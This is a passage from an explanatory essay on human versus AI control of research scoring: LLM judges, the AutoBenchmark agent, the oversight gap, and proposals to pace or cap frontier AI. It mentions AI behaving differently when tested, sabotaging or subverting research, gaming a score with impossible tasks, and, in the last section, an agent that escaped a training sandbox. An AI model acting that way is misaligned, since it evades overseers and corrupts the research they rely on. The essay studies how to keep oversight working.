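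In an ordinary search for a classifier, people want accuracy and reward it, so the score reflects their goal fairly directly. In an open-ended search, the experimenter sets up conditions that might lead to something valuable, much as a government sets rules for an economy, and has less control over the result.

Biological evolution illustrates both gaps. It selected for survival and reproduction, and produced human intelligence without selecting for it directly. It also gave people drives such as hunger, which helped them survive in the past but can now lead to obesity. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to warn about mesa-optimizers. Ecoffet and colleagues add that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans don't devote themselves to reproduction. An agent that could never depart from its explicit incentives might be easier to control, but it would also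 act on any mistake in them.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how far people can control an open-ended search. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of an open-ended process. But the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and did nothing about the pests they were meant to control. The researchers propose measuring a search's predictability by stopping it partway, copying it, and running the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge.

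They also want automatic ways to interpret unfamiliar networks, since existing tools often need manual work and suit particular architectures. They raise the further problem of finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. This hardly matters for a classifier, which can safely give wrong labels during a test. But the search has to run an agent to score it, and a dangerous agent could do harm before the search can reject it.

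## Who sets the score when AI also writes the tests?

Dong and Yang set every part of the score for their small classifier, from the choice of measure to the length of training. In newer systems, a "human-set" score is often only partly set by people, because a language model makes some of the choices behind it.

People can influence a search at six points.

| Decision | What it involves | Who makes it |
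|---|---|---|
| The aim | What the search is for | Almost always people |
| The score | What counts, and how much | Usually people, but a language model's opinion made up a third of ASI-Arch's score |
| The data behind the score | The pictures, questions or judgments it comes from | People or models; Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges |
| Changes during a run | When to change direction or the rules | People, in the Dublin project |
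| The move to a larger scale | Which designs get a full training run | People, or a rule they wrote beforehand, such as AgentNAS's rule of retraining the top eight |
| Release | Whether anyone may use the result | People |

Automation has gone furthest in the second and third rows. Models now create training data, set themselves problems and grade their own answers, as Weston and Foerster (2025) describe in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Using a language model as a judge is a standard part of building leading models.

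### Language models as judges

In ASI-Arch's three-part score, the judge's rating can change which design wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one design scores 0.95 on both measured parts and gets 0.60 from the judge, while another scores 0.90 on both and gets 0.75 from the judge. The second design wins, with an average of 0.850 against 0.833, although it did worse on both measurements. People chose the judge's criteria of novelty, efficiency and elegance, but no person gave either rating.

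Such ratings are hard to check because nobody has a correct answer for elegance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a similar problem with proposals for AI safety research. They had a language model write 135 proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

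Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the rest did no better than chance. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because Baig and colleagues compared 19 models, and the top score among 19 independent guessers would also average about 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But Fable 5 may have some real ability, since it rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time.

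Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

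People are also inconsistent judges. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases, so replacing the model with one busy expert would not necessarily give a search a much better score.

Models may do better when the question has a measurable answer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Predicting benchmark results is closer to what an architecture search needs from a judge than giving an opinion on safety proposals, but it only helps people who already have a good benchmark.

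*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six language models that had read the literature as it stood in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people pursued. This comparison could miss good ideas that nobody else had, but expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

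### An agent that builds a benchmark

A judge fills in one part of a score that people designed. AutoBenchmark, which Li and colleagues at Meta presented in October 2026 alongside HackBench, gives an agent the whole job of deciding what to measure and how. The agent has to build a benchmark for other research agents, in three stages:

1. It chooses an ability to test, collects source material, and writes ten tasks with instructions, grading rules and a reference solution.
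2. Other agents, called solvers, attempt the tasks, and a language model grades their answers by those rules.
3. A language model reviews the benchmark itself, and the agent revises it.

The loop runs ten times. The researchers count a lower solver score as better because it means a harder benchmark, and a test that every model passes reveals little about the strongest ones. An agent can easily game this score by setting impossible tasks, so Li and colleagues require the agent's reference solution to score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the grading program before any solver starts.

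The review then checks whether the tasks measure the intended ability, whether they are correct, feasible, and useful, and whether the benchmark is acceptable overall. Each new version builds on the hardest earlier version that passed all five checks.

The checks caught problems that the score could not show. In one case, supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, so the solvers did very well. The score alone would have suggested that the tasks were just too easy. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university home page. During one run, a version that scored 47.4 was the hardest so far but failed the feasibility check. The loop went back to an earlier version and eventually produced one that scored 43.5 and passed all the checks.

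Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave the agent. In one run, the agent received only general rules and chose its own subject. In others, a person described the aim in one sentence, or wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. Rebuttal Bench tests judgments of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a paper. Graveyard Bench tests whether earlier studies have already shown a proposed research idea to be a dead end.

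The table gives the scores, out of 100, of two solvers whose results the agent never saw.

| Benchmark and human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that Opus 5 almost completely solved. Detailed direction made the tasks harder for both solvers, but a single sentence of direction had a smaller and less consistent effect.

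The scores of Nemotron and Opus 5 are better evidence than those of Muse Spark 1.1, which both built the benchmarks and attempted them. The loop selects the version on which Muse Spark did worst, so its low score is partly bad luck, as in the winner's curse. The other two models' scores played no part in that selection.

A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, gives the cleanest comparison. In it, agents repair code that runs without errors but trains a network badly. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. In one copy, the agent writing the benchmark continued alone. In the other, people told it to set tasks lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaved. Nemotron scored 83.8 on the first copy's final benchmark and 48.8 on the second's. Both copies had the same subject, source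 material and agent, so the three instructions probably explain the difference.

Still, this was one split of one run. The undirected condition was also a single run, and because the agent chose its own subject, the comparison with Rebuttal Bench can't separate the effect of human direction from that of the topic. Each solver attempted each of the ten tasks once. With so few tasks, Opus 5's score of 65.9 has a standard error of up to 15 points, so its 17-point drop on Rebuttal Bench could be due to chance. The case depends on several solvers and benchmarks changing in the same direction.

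The same model, Muse Spark, wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and carried out the five quality checks, so an error in its knowledge of a subject could affect every stage. A stronger model might need less help, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. They say nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgment of which problems are worth making difficult.

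### Inside the loop or outside it

Weston and Foerster argue that people should stay involved in research, working with AI at every stage from choosing problems to analyzing errors. They call this co-improvement and contrast it with self-improvement, where the goal is to remove people as soon as possible.

The case for people and AI doing research together rests on speed and safety. People and AI are currently good at different things, and major advances have needed new data and new methods together, such as the ImageNet photographs and the network AlexNet. Finding these combinations took many wrong turns, so better collaboration should shorten the search. It should also be safer, because people who take part in each step have more chances to redirect the work. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as an instruction to "solve AI" that leaves out what people need.

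This position paper reports no experiments of its own. AutoBenchmark provides some support for the claim about speed, although Weston also worked on that project. But the advantage may be temporary. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and once it no longer needs help, keeping people involved could slow research down, a delay that the safety argument would have to justify.

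Co-improvement could also involve fewer people than its name suggests. Li and colleagues train agents to work better with people by using simulated humans during reinforcement learning. This makes practice more practical, but the simulator is a proxy, and an agent might learn to do well with it without becoming easier for real researchers to work with.

Drexler, by contrast, thinks oversight can happen outside the research loop. AutoBenchmark partly fits this view, because much of the useful direction came before the loop began. The SilentTrain result fits less well, because people had to work out why a run had stalled. People also had to notice when the Dublin agent was stuck. Outside oversight works best when people can anticipate what the search will need, or when its results are easy to check afterwards.

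Human review also has to keep up with the agents. Suppose agents produce 60 code changes a week that need review, and people can review 50, leaving 10 unchecked. If the agents become twice as fast and the reviewers don't, there are 120 changes to review and 70 go unchecked, seven times as many as before.

### Measuring the shortfall

Chan and colleagues call this shortfall the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work, introducing errors that people don't notice, or leaving researchers with less practical knowledge of their own code. It could also narrow it, because AI systems leave detailed logs, can help with monitoring, and may free people from routine work. Benchmark scores don't show which effect is larger, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures.

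| Source | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Skill at AI research tasks; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result |
| Staff surveys | Use of AI and gains in productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; share of AI-produced work with defects; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
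| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

Permission lists and surveys would show who sets the score in an architecture search. The lists would reveal whether an agent can change the evaluation code or start a larger training run without asking. Surveys could record whether a person chose the design for that run or just accepted an agent's recommendation.

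The measures work best together. Using AI more in important decisions might be harmless if its work is reliable, but Chan and colleagues would be concerned if defects were also rising. Each measure has weaknesses. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and an experiment that tells an AI to commit sabotage doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted. Companies may also be reluctant to publish the most useful figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments.

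### A wait between generations

In late 2026, the heads of two leading companies proposed ways to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on the risks can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a general pause but outlines legislation including a speed limit.

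Under this proposal, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The delay alone doesn't require anyone to make a decision, but Amodei combines it with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block training or use. Together, these measures would give people the time to examine a model, and the authority to stop it, before it starts designing its successor.

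Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that even a limited wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The newspaper also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

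Critics who want a larger slowdown say the waits are too short. If six more generations remain, as Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes, 14 days for each adds up to only 84 days. Two other analyses use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
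| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous abilities |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They note that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide an extra year or two. The two analyses share a forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain.

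Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer. He prefers limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks the safest course is to pause that research and negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic also faces the opposite criticism. In September, Amodei wrote that its support for regulation had led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

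The rule's wording clearly bars a new model from redesigning its own successor. It is less clear whether the same model could run an architecture search on small networks for another purpose, if people later used the winning design in a leading model. ASI-Arch's search began with networks of 20 million weights, and its ideas carried over to other families of network.

### A limit on ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether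 people can still monitor what models do. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism goes too far if the companies agree on numerical limits and an independent body enforces them, but for now it is hard to answer.

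OpenAI suggests measuring the limit by perplexity, which again raises the problem of choosing a score. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same log-perplexity but very different abilities, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable through later training. Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies searching for architectures under such a limit would have a reason to favor designs whose abilities perplexity doesn't capture.

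Both proposals therefore need other tests, and tests stop being useful as models improve. Chan and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Companies and evaluators will have to keep writing harder ones, and they may well ask models to help. AutoBenchmark suggests that if they leave the whole job to a model like Muse Spark, they could end up with tests the strongest models have already nearly solved.
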